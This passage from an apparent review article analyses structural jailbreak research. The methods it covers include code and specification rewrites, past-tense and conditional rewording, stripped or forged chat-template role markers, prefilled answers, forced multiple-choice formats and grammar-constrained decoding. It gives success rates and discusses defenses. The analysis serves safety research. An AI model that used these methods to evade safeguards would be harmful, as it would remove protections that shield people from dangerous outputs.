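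Results copied from one paper to another can mislead. QueryAttack's comparison uses the 89% success rate on GPT-4o reported in the original CodeAttack paper, but CodeMimicry reran CodeAttack and measured 36%. The model version, the requests and the judge may all have differed between the two tests. If the comparison had used 36%, CodeAttack would have looked like a failure instead of a close rival to QueryAttack.

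Another CodeMimicry experiment varied the ordinary language around the code. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with the full instructions, 32% without the wording that forbids a refusal, and 36% with the code alone. More than half of the 90% success rate thus depends on telling the model in plain language not to refuse, which is one of the oldest jailbreak tricks. The 36% for code alone is close to the 37.7% that StructuralSleight's best template reached on the same model, though the two studies used different judges and numbers of attempts.

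### Mathematical and logical notation

Two papers restate requests in formal notation. *Logic Jailbreak* (2025) translates them into formal logic and includes an explicit condition that the translation must keep the meaning. Let $x$ be the request, $\mathcal{F}$ the translation and $\tau$ a minimum similarity. The attacker looks for the $\mathcal{F}$ that makes the model $\mathcal{M}$ least likely to refuse:

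$$\max_{\mathcal{F}} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{F}(x)) \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{refuse}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, \mathcal{F}(x)) \ge \tau$$

The condition rules out translations that lose the request, but the objective is too broad. It counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even an irrelevant one from a model that can't follow the formula.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested whether the notation itself has any effect. In three of their attacks, a helper model turned the request into a real problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. In the other three, a program added mathematical symbols to the original words or split the words among the terms of an equation. Each attack was tried once on each of the 159 HarmBench requests that StructTransform also used.

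Across the four models tested with all six attacks, the versions written by the helper model succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 11% for the versions with added notation and 8% for the plain requests. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding notation lowered the success rate from 10.7% to at most 3.1%.

This fits the difference between StructuralSleight's basic attack, which leaves the request in its original words, and StructTransform, which rewrites it. A structure seems to make an attack much more effective when it replaces the sentence than when it surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues note that their two groups of prompts also differed in length, complexity and layout. The instructions differed too, since the prompts from the helper model asked for a solution and a concrete real-world example, while the others asked the target model to decode the message and respond. Zhang and colleagues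 call the request for an example critical to the attack, so an obvious next test would be to give both groups the same instructions.

### Engineering specifications

A specification describes a program for someone else to write. For a greenhouse controller, it might list the temperature settings, the functions that open the vents and start the pump, when each function should run, and which programming language to use. In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for malicious software as specifications.

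They compared rewriting requests as specifications with the simpler trick of removing suspicious words. They tested five small open models on 104 requests, each written as prose and as a specification, with and without the suspicious words.

| Version | Refusal rate, lowest to highest over five models |
|---|---|
| Prose, suspicious words kept | 74% to 100% |
| Prose, suspicious words removed | 38% to 66% |
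| Specification, suspicious words kept | 0% to 9% |
| Specification, suspicious words removed | 0% to 7% |

The specification reduced refusals far more than the change of vocabulary did, even though the suspicious words were still there. This suggests that these models, at least, weren't reacting only to alarming words. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications also give the model a role, add technical detail and require code without commentary. Any of these could have contributed to the drop in refusals.

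Models that rarely refused didn't always give useful answers. Mistral-7B refused none of the specifications without suspicious words, but 53 of its 104 answers degenerated into junk. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a stronger version of the attack by running the code the models wrote. An attack counted as a success only if the program ran to the end in a sealed environment and did what the request had asked for. Across eight models and 1,280 tests, 28.9% of attempts succeeded and the models refused 10.3%. In the remaining three-fifths, the models didn't refuse but also didn't produce a working harmful program.

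For one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the study's results can be compared directly with a judge's verdicts. The judge marked 107 of the 160 attacks as successful, but only 53 produced code that worked. The test that ran the code may be somewhat too strict, because it stopped programs after 20 seconds and gave them no internet access. Even so, if judges overcount successes this much for other structural attacks on code, many of the success rates above 90% should be considerably lower.

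### When the model can't follow the format

A structured prompt makes two demands on the model: it has to work out the request, and it has to decide whether to answer. Let $u$ be the share of prompts it understands and $r$ the share of those that it refuses. Ignoring other kinds of failure, the success rate is

$$\text{success} = u(1 - r)$$

A weak model that understands 40% of the prompts and refuses 10% of those gives harmful answers 36% of the time. A strong model that understands 95% and refuses 60% of those gives harmful answers 38% of the time. The attack looks about equally strong against both, although the second model's safety training is working much better.

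Several of the results above probably reflect $u$ more than $r$. Zhang and colleagues' set-theory attack succeeded less often on Vicuna-13B (44.7%) than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56.6%), even though Vicuna is a 2023 chat model with no explicit safety training. They suspect that Vicuna is too weak at mathematics. Their judge also had only two labels, jailbreak and refusal, so it presumably counted a confused model's answers as refusals. In StructTransform, the combined attacks never worked on models built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. After the researchers switched to a simpler encoding, at least one of the benchmark's eight attacks worked on 90% or more of requests.

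Work on harmless tasks supports this interpretation. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three Claude models that had received science questions in cipher. How well a model decoded the question correlated strongly (0.79) with how well it answered.

Requiring a model to answer in a set format can also lower its accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard mathematics problems and required the solution in a detailed JSON layout. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of space, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed (89.3% and 88.7%). Haiku lost only 8 points when similarly detailed instructions let it answer in prose. On easy problems, JSON made little difference to any model. Fan's problems were in plain language, so the lower accuracy came from writing the format, not reading it. Many structural attacks require the model to do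 both, and StructTransform also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some short.

These drawbacks mainly affect weaker models, so Yoosuf and colleagues expect structural attacks to become more dangerous as models improve. That will happen only if safety training does not improve too, and some newer models are harder to attack.

### Results on newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the HarmBench requests, formal logic succeeded 32.1% of the time on GPT-5, against 58.5% on the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 refused or deflected most of the rest, with some help from an outside filter that blocks certain requests about biology. The improvement was smaller on JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests, where set theory still succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash showed no improvement, with set theory succeeding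 on 67.3% of the HarmBench requests, slightly more than on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

CodeMimicry reached 96% on the chat version of GPT-5, but it had five attempts, revised its prompts after each failure and used the older AdvBench requests, so its result is not directly comparable with these figures.

Chen and colleagues' SpecCloak tests, from October 2026, include the newest models. The table shows the results of 160 malicious programming tasks on five of the eight models tested.

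| Model | Working harmful program | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 83 | 3 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 1 | 95 |
| o4-mini | 53 | 46 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 27 | 1 | 132 |
| Kimi2.7-Code | 17 | 74 | 69 |

GPT-5.6-terra refused only one specification but still produced few working harmful programs. Some of the 132 answers in the last column may be the safe partial answers that OpenAI's newer training rewards, although programs that didn't run would also be counted there. The specification format doesn't fully explain why the model refused so rarely. A version of the attack without either the specification template or the prompt-refinement step met only five refusals from GPT-5.6-terra, though it produced just six working programs.

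Older attacks did worse on the same model. In 160 attempts, QueryAttack produced 11 working programs and was refused 77 times. GCG suffixes produced none and were refused all 160 times. On this model, at least, structural attacks still work some of the time, but the classic token-level attack no longer does.

These experiments don't include the strongest models of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested flagship models from four companies in June and July, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, against many kinds of jailbreaks. Models were generally harder to jailbreak when they reasoned more before answering, which is consistent with QueryAttack succeeding less often on o1 than on GPT-4o. Those tests didn't measure structured formats separately, so it is still unknown how often a query or a half-written program works on these models.

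## Grammatical form: sentence patterns and tense

Grammar can affect refusal even when a request stays in plain English instead of being rewritten as a query or an unfinished program. Adding a familiar kind of sentence, turning a command into a question, or putting a verb in the past tense can all change how often a model refuses, though not always in the direction an attacker wants.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

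A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" runs adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle, and so does "Where is Oslo situated?" If most questions with this pattern in the training data are about geography, a model may come to treat the pattern itself as a sign of geography. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template $t$ spuriously predictive of a subject area, or domain, $d$ when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

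$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t)$$

To find out whether models rely on such links, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on 21,606 examples. Each example joined a pair of names from Wikipedia data, such as a place and its country, and each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, such as a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, so that no single word revealed the subject. The models then had to complete pairs, sometimes in the pattern they had seen for that kind of fact and sometimes in a pattern from another domain.

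Shaib and colleagues also varied the sentence in several ways. The table illustrates each version with their Paris question and gives the 7-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on the fine-tuned facts.

| Version | Illustration | Pattern from the same domain | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 92% | 51% |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 43% |
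| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 49% |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 75% | 63% |

With the exact wording, the model scored 41 points lower when the sentence pattern came from another domain. The smallest model lost 51 points and the largest 54, so size didn't help. Substituting antonyms barely lowered scores within a domain, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. That may be a little strong. In one of their antonym sentences, a place seems to "lack a superficial detachment" from its country, and this double negative arguably still connects the two.

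The disfluent sentences keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on that sequence alone should complete them well, but none of the three chat models got more than 24% right within a domain. In the published examples for countries, the synonym and antonym versions keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a" in place, while the disfluent version replaces most of them. The models may have learned an arrangement of familiar words as much as a grammatical pattern.

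Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned. When they replaced words with synonyms in a task that involves labelling the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o was 69% accurate within a domain and 36% accurate across domains. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both cases. The method probably exaggerates the drops, because it counted a pattern as "in-domain" for an item if the model had answered correctly with the exact wording, and as "cross-domain" if it had not. A model that has failed with one wording will often fail again with a close synonym, whatever the cause.

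The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on the data the patterns came from. They didn't test reasoning models.

### Familiar sentences and refusal

OLMo-2's fine-tuning data includes the question "Can you guide me on how to bomb an interview?", with a refusal as the correct response. The pattern of the question's opening words appears 87 times in the WildJailbreak part of the data. Shaib and colleagues added a stock instruction from a set of chain-of-thought exercises, in which a model writes out its reasoning. Those exercises contain no refusals. With the instruction added, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct explained how to fail an interview.

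They then took 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and added a chain-of-thought or mathematics template before or after each one. Without a template, the model refused 40% of the requests. The table shows how often it refused with a template.

| Version of the template | Chain-of-thought, before | Chain-of-thought, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
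| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

The chain-of-thought templates reduced refusals in nine cases out of ten, and the mathematics templates raised them in eight out of ten. (The paper's text says that mathematics templates also reduced refusals, but its own table supports this only for the synonym and antonym versions placed before the request.)

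This result casts doubt on the proposed explanation. If chain-of-thought templates work because the model has never seen a refusal in that kind of exercise, mathematics templates should work too, since those exercises presumably contain hardly any refusals either. But one mathematics template nearly doubled the refusal rate. An attacker couldn't have predicted this from the template's subject and would have had to try it.

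The results also suggest that grammar matters less than the paper claims. The exact and synonym versions have the same sequence of parts of speech, yet the model refused 2.5% of requests with the exact version and 35.7% with the synonym version. It refused 34.9% with the paraphrase, which doesn't keep that sequence. The large drop in refusals therefore seems to depend on the particular words the model saw in training.

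Shaib and colleagues show some harmful answers but report no success rate for the 1,000 requests. The model may sometimes have done the added exercise without giving any useful help. The wording of the harmful request also stays the same, as in StructuralSleight's basic attack, so the test is more about what surrounds a request than about its grammar.

### The past tense

Rewording a request in the past tense changes its grammar. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced this attack in 2024 and tested it on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with up to 20 rewordings of each. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and a single rewording was enough for 57%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2% to 78% on o1-preview. Under a second judge, which required specific details, the rates after rewording were 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet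 and 50% for o1-preview.

Under the stricter judge, GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna and requests reworded in the past tense both succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded 1% of the time and the past-tense requests 65%. Whatever OpenAI had done by 2024 to stop the suffixes evidently didn't cover a change of tense.

The attack worked almost every time on most models for requests about hacking and fraud, but less often for requests about harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the latter contain more telltale words, which remain when the tense changes.

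They think the models' refusal examples were mostly in the present tense, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on requests about other topics. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless borderline requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

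### Commands and questions

The original JailbreakBench requests are all commands, while the past-tense versions are questions. The 2024 comparison therefore changed two things at once.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Mood Matters*. They had a language model rewrite each of the 100 requests in seven other forms, including questions in three tenses, a passive question and a conditional. A harmless command such as "Explain how to bake sourdough" might become "How do people bake sourdough?" or "If someone wanted to bake sourdough, how would they do it?" They tried each version ten times on each of 16 open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

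The conditional was the most successful form on every model. Its lead over the command ranged from 15 points on Tulu 3 70B to 71 points on Apertus 8B. In three of the eight model families, the lead was wider on the larger model. The past tense is therefore one of several weak spots, and the conditional is a worse one.

Klerings and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In the public fine-tuning data for three model families, commands made up 59% to 87% of the English prompts they classified as either commands or questions, depending on the family and training stage. To test whether this mattered, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B three times on a sample of the Tulu data, once without safety examples, once with safety examples phrased as commands, and once with safety examples in mixed forms. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which at least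 one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Verb turned into a noun | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
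| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

In the middle column, which is probably closest to ordinary safety training, rephrasing a command as a present-tense question raises the success rate from 0% to 38%, and putting the question in the past tense adds another 20 points. So about two-thirds of the effect on this one small model comes from asking a question instead of giving a command.

Training on mixed examples cut the conditional's success rate from 85% to 8% with little change in general ability. But the success rate of plain commands rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the mixture contained fewer safety examples in that form while the rest of the training data still encouraged obeying commands. That would be a poor trade-off for a developer, since commands are the most obvious way to make a harmful request. Klerings and colleagues used only a tenth of the original data and present the experiment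 as a test of the cause, not as a finished defence.

Safety data doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because even without any safety examples (first column), the conditional succeeded more than twice as often as the command. Some of the difference must come from pre-training, from the ordinary conversations, or from the rewording making the request easier to satisfy.

Klerings and colleagues also changed the internal activations of a small model, Gemma-2 2B, without changing the prompt. They found a feature, a direction in those activations, that an automatic labelling tool associates with commands. When they amplified it, the model refused all 97 harmful non-commands it had previously answered. Amplifying random features caused refusal 18% of the time on average. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless look-alikes it had answered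 before, so the feature seems to increase refusal whether or not the request is harmful. Weakening it on harmful commands produced harmful answers only 8% of the time. Command wording contributes to refusal in this model, but the model can usually refuse without it.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

By mid-2025, some models resisted past-tense requests better than others. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 alongside its own models, using 60 forbidden questions, each presented in about 20 altered forms. Putting the questions in the past tense worked best against the two Claude models, which largely resisted simple changes of style, JSON formatting and translation. OpenAI's o3 resisted the past tense better than the Claude models did, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable to it.

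OpenAI gives no separate success rates for the past tense and warns that its automatic grader made many mistakes. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one, the original question asked for effective ways to promote racism, and the Claude models answered the past-tense version with an account of segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, much of which could appear in a school history book.

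Said and Sani (2025) report newer figures in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. They wrote 60 requests about crimes and abuses familiar in Nigeria, from online fraud to tampering with electricity meters, and sent each version once to each of three leading models of late 2025. The table shows the share of safe answers in English.

| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
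| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |

The past tense still made a large difference, and the results in Hausa, a West African language, were similar, with between 15% and 22% of past-tense answers being safe. The low scores in the present tense suggest that many of the requests, such as how to cheat in a supervised exam, fall in areas where these models are already fairly permissive. The rewordings also added a time frame, such as "5 years ago" or ten years in the future, so tense wasn't the only change. The future tense made answers safer here, though in 2024 it had made most models easier to attack. The added time frame may explain this, because a prediction about how people will cheat in ten years is of little use to someone who wants to cheat now.

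Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the flagship text models of 2026. For image generators, Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, reports that past-tense rewording alone, with a budget of eight steps, succeeded on 41% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 57% to Google's Nano Banana Pro and 71% to the older open model Stable Diffusion XL. A version that adapted to the model's replies reached 56%, 69% and 88%. (The abstract gives higher figures, which the detailed results don't support.)

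Mukhopadhyay also tried swapping the verbs mechanically, without the fluent historical phrasing that a language model adds. On Stable Diffusion, the adaptive attack succeeded 62% of the time with swapped verbs and 88% with fluent rewording, compared with 31% for the original requests. Both the tense and the historical framing seem to help. But Stable Diffusion's main safeguard checks the finished image rather than the prompt, so at least some of the gain must come from the rewording changing what the model draws.

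## Role markers and imposed answer formats

Besides the request itself, a model's reply depends on the chat template, which marks who is speaking, and on any answer format imposed by an instruction or software setting. An attacker can change either without rewording the request.

### Missing markers and ready-made openings

A model is trained to follow its chat template, but an attacker with enough access can send input in a different layout. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent the 520 AdvBench requests to eight models from 2023 and 2024 in altered layouts. In one, they removed every role marker and delimiter. In another, they replaced the model's own template with OpenAI's ChatML template. In a third, they kept the right template but added the first words of a compliant answer after the assistant marker, so that the model had to continue what looked like its own reply. The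 table shows how often a separate model judged the responses of the four open models harmful.

| Model | Normal layout | No markers | ChatML | Answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |

Except on Vicuna, the foreign template weakened refusal only slightly, so refusal can't depend entirely on the exact markers a model saw in training. Any recognisable conversation may be enough to trigger it. Without markers, the model may be less likely to treat the text as a conversation and may go back to continuing it as a pre-trained model would. Some of those continuations are useless to an attacker. Vicuna avoided stock refusal phrases 90.6% of the time without markers, but fewer than half of those replies can have been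 harmful.

The attack in the last column exploits the same weakness as GCG, but the attacker writes the agreeable opening directly instead of searching for a prompt that produces it. This requires an interface that accepts part of the assistant's turn, which some commercial services offered but ordinary chat windows do not. With openings tailored to each request, the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time on Claude 2.1 and 11.0% on Claude 3 Opus. Another set of openings reached 48.1% on Claude 3 Opus.

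Jiang and colleagues largely removed the weakness by fine-tuning Vicuna on altered layouts. The success rate of attacks that begin the model's answer for it fell from 89.4% to 1.9%, but the model's score on a test of conversational ability also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10.

### Forged markers

An attacker who can't change the template can still type text that looks like part of it. A genuine marker is usually a single reserved token. As a defense, developers can set the tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, to break up any imitation into ordinary tokens, so the model receives different input even though the characters are the same.

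In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much this protects a model against prompt injection; they did not study refusal. An AI agent read a tool's output that contained a forged turn with new instructions, and the attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker had named. The researchers encoded the same forged text once with reserved tokens and once with ordinary ones. To match the length of the longer ordinary-token prompt, they split harmless text elsewhere in the reserved-token version into more tokens. The table gives the results for 400 cases in which the injected instruction told the agent to call a harmful tool.

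| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | No template, plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On the first three models, the forged turn worked mainly because of the reserved tokens. During chat training, these tokens appear only where a new turn begins, so a model may learn to treat them as proof of one. Qwen3-8B relied mostly on the text. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it acted, the attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with ordinary tokens and rose slightly with reserved tokens. The reasoning had apparently helped the attacker by letting the model infer from the imitated markers that someone new was speaking.

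Breaking up imitated role markers is therefore worth doing, but the standard tokenizer option covers only the tokens that a developer has declared special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option missed the markers that surround tool output, where an injected instruction would normally arrive. An attacker can also try other spellings of the markers. In a search of more than 100 candidates per model, the best spelling came within 12.2 points of the undefended attack on every model, and within 1.6 points on GLM-4.5.

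Plain-text imitations also work on leading closed models. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, planted forged user turns in tool output and measured how often models obeyed them, compared with the same instructions sent by the user. GPT-5.4 obeyed 47.8% of the forged instructions and 49.8% of the genuine ones. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 29.7% and 28.6%, so forging the user turn did not reduce compliance. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two somewhat better, with 22.0% and 34.8%. The test conditions favored the attacker, since nothing filtered the tool output for suspicious characters.

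The forgeries combined two cues, the layout of a user turn and the style of a user's message. Edelman and colleagues tested the cues separately by asking models who had sent a given snippet. Layout was mainly what fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, while style more often fooled GPT-5.4. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that style can almost override a genuine marker. Text in the assistant's style, placed inside markers for tool output, registered as 85% to 98% assistant text in the models' internal activations.

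Edelman and colleagues found that training against one cue gave little protection against the other. After they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, forged layout in Qwen's own format still misled it. Training on forged layout did not make the model more resistant to misleading style.

These results matter less for jailbreaks than their size suggests. A jailbreaker is already the user, so posing as one presumably won't get a refused request answered. A jailbreaker would do better to pose as the assistant, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests, or as the developer. The newer studies show that models still misidentify who is speaking, but they didn't measure how often this produces a forbidden answer.

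### Multiple choice without a way to decline

An attacker needs no special access to ask a multiple-choice question. Suppose again that a developer has trained a model never to name French rivers. A user asks which river is best for a boating holiday in France and offers four options: the Loire, the Seine, the Dordogne and the Garonne. Every option breaks the rule, and there is no option to decline. The model can still refuse in its own words, but the format encourages comparing the options rather than deciding whether to answer.

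For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and translated them into English. The questions covered five kinds of harm, including fraud, violence and surveillance, and each had four harmful options. They tested 14 models on the questions in seven formats. The first was the open question alone. The next three added the options and made the demand for a choice more explicit, the fifth also asked for a reason, and the last two asked for a procedure as well.

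They counted an answer as severe if it contained usable steps or substantially lowered the barrier to causing harm. The average share of severe answers rose from 5.0% for the open question to 51.7% for the fifth format in English, and from 4.7% to 53.4% in Chinese. The share fell to 44.1% in English and 31.6% in Chinese for the seventh format, which asked for more detail, perhaps because a request for a procedure looks more like the requests that models have learned to refuse.

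The averages combine results that differ widely between models. The next table shows results for the fifth format in English, with and without a fifth option that read "I refuse to answer". It uses a looser measure, which also counts answers that endorse a harmful option without giving usable steps.

| Model | Harmful options only | With an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
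| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |

Adding one line with a new answer option nearly removed the problem for most of these models, but Llama-3.1-8B chose that option only 2.0% of the time. On this small model, the multiple-choice format was a stronger attack than a GCG suffix, which succeeded on 25.7% of the same questions with one attempt per question.

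GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on questions that GPT-5 had written in Chinese. Their highest attack success rates across the seven formats were 82.7% and 99.7%, respectively. Chen and colleagues warn that these questions may differ from the human-written ones in wording, directness and ambiguity. GPT-5 may have written milder questions, in which case some of the "harmful" answers would be fairly harmless.

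Much of the harmful content comes from the answer options. Removing them while still asking GPT-4o to answer and explain cut the attack's success rate on the Chinese questions from 31.0% to 8.7%. When the questions stayed harmful but the options were harmless, four models gave severe answers at most 2.0% of the time. The models still chose an option but rarely added anything dangerous. An attacker who has to write four plausible harmful answers already knows part of what the model is supposed to withhold, although the model's explanation may add to that knowledge.

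The instruction about how to answer a multiple-choice question can affect refusal more than the options do. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They selected 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. Given only the question and options, the model started its reply with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals, with a probability of about 0.5. Telling it to answer with only a letter cut this to about 0.05, whether the instruction came from the system message or the user.

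Epifantsev and colleagues found attention heads that push the model towards answering with one of the four letters. Switching off the ten strongest raised the probability that the model would begin with a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This supports their view that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small and didn't appear in Qwen3-8B.

Such a result is more worrying for safety testing than for misuse. A single answer letter gives an attacker very little, but a developer who tests a model only with multiple-choice questions would measure the model's knowledge and learn almost nothing about which requests it would refuse.

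### Formats that the software enforces

In all these tests, the model could have ignored the instruction and refused. Constrained decoding can take that possibility away. A developer who wants to sort restaurant reviews might supply this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sentiment": {"enum": ["positive", "negative", "neutral"]}
  },
  "required": ["sentiment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
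}
```

The answer must contain a field called "sentiment" with one of three values. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that converts such a schema into a grammar and uses it to restrict the model's tokens. At each step, the software works out the set $V_G$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

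$$p_G(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{w \in V_G} p(w \mid x)} \quad \text{for } v \in V_G$$

If the review is blank, the model might give "unknown" a probability of 90% as the sentiment value, "neutral" 6%, "positive" 3% and "negative" 1% (treating each word as one token for simplicity). The schema excludes "unknown", so the other three are rescaled to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the software will report a sentiment even though there was nothing to classify. The schema would exclude a refusal such as "I can't help with that" in the same way.

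A schema that only appears in the prompt can have a similar effect. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed models a social media post with a count of its replies but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction 2% of the time in prose and 100% of the time when it had to fill in required fields. When every field allowed it to say that there was insufficient evidence, it never invented one. In all 40 trials with required fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format and explained the problem in prose.

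The type of field also affects how a model responds. When GPT-5.5 was given a customer support ticket without the call transcript, it always made up a value for the sentiment field, which had a fixed list of choices. In the free-text quotation field, it always wrote that no quotation was available. Including free-text fields in a schema can therefore give a model a way to refuse.

Usman also enforced the format on five small open models. Even when the grammar allowed "insufficient evidence", the models never output it in the fields that mattered, just as Llama-3.1-8B did not choose its extra option.

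Two studies have tested enforced formats with harmful requests. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, asked ten models for malicious programs and restricted the answers to valid code. The average success rate rose from 22% to 67% on five models accessed through commercial services, including GPT-5, and from 55% to 82% on five that the researchers ran themselves. Under a stricter measure, which counted only code judged to do what the request described, the averages for the two groups rose from 11% to 37% and from 37% to 55%. An AI judge made both assessments without running the code.

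Zhang, Lu and Li argue that the grammar prevents a model from refusing in ordinary language. Models have learned to refuse in prose, and a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help" isn't valid code, although a program can include a refusal in a comment. GPT-5 often avoided complying by writing a program that did nothing, which may be why the attack's success rates against it, 55% and 50% on the two test sets, were lower than those against most other models.

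Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report even higher success rates in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. Across five sets of harmful requests, their strongest attack succeeded on average 94.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro when no outside filter checked the format. The attack used the format to do more than exclude refusals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of constrained decoding. The researchers left out Claude because Anthropic's public interface had no comparable feature. Anthropic now describes such a feature in *Structured outputs*, but neither study tested it or any successor to GPT-5.

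A service can enforce a format and still let the model refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that the model can return instead of an answer that fits the schema, and the company's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, still lists it. The results on GPT-5 suggest that the model often fails to use this option under attack.

### When the attacker controls a setting

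StructTransform's attacker controls only the text of the prompt. An attacker who can also choose the grammar $G$ has a second thing to vary, and looks for a transformation $\varphi$ and a grammar such that

$$M_G(p \oplus \varphi) \in \mathcal{R}_h(p)$$

where $M_G$ is the model with its output restricted to $G$. The transformation can be empty. Zhang, Lu and Li's attack sends the malicious request unchanged and does all its work through the setting.

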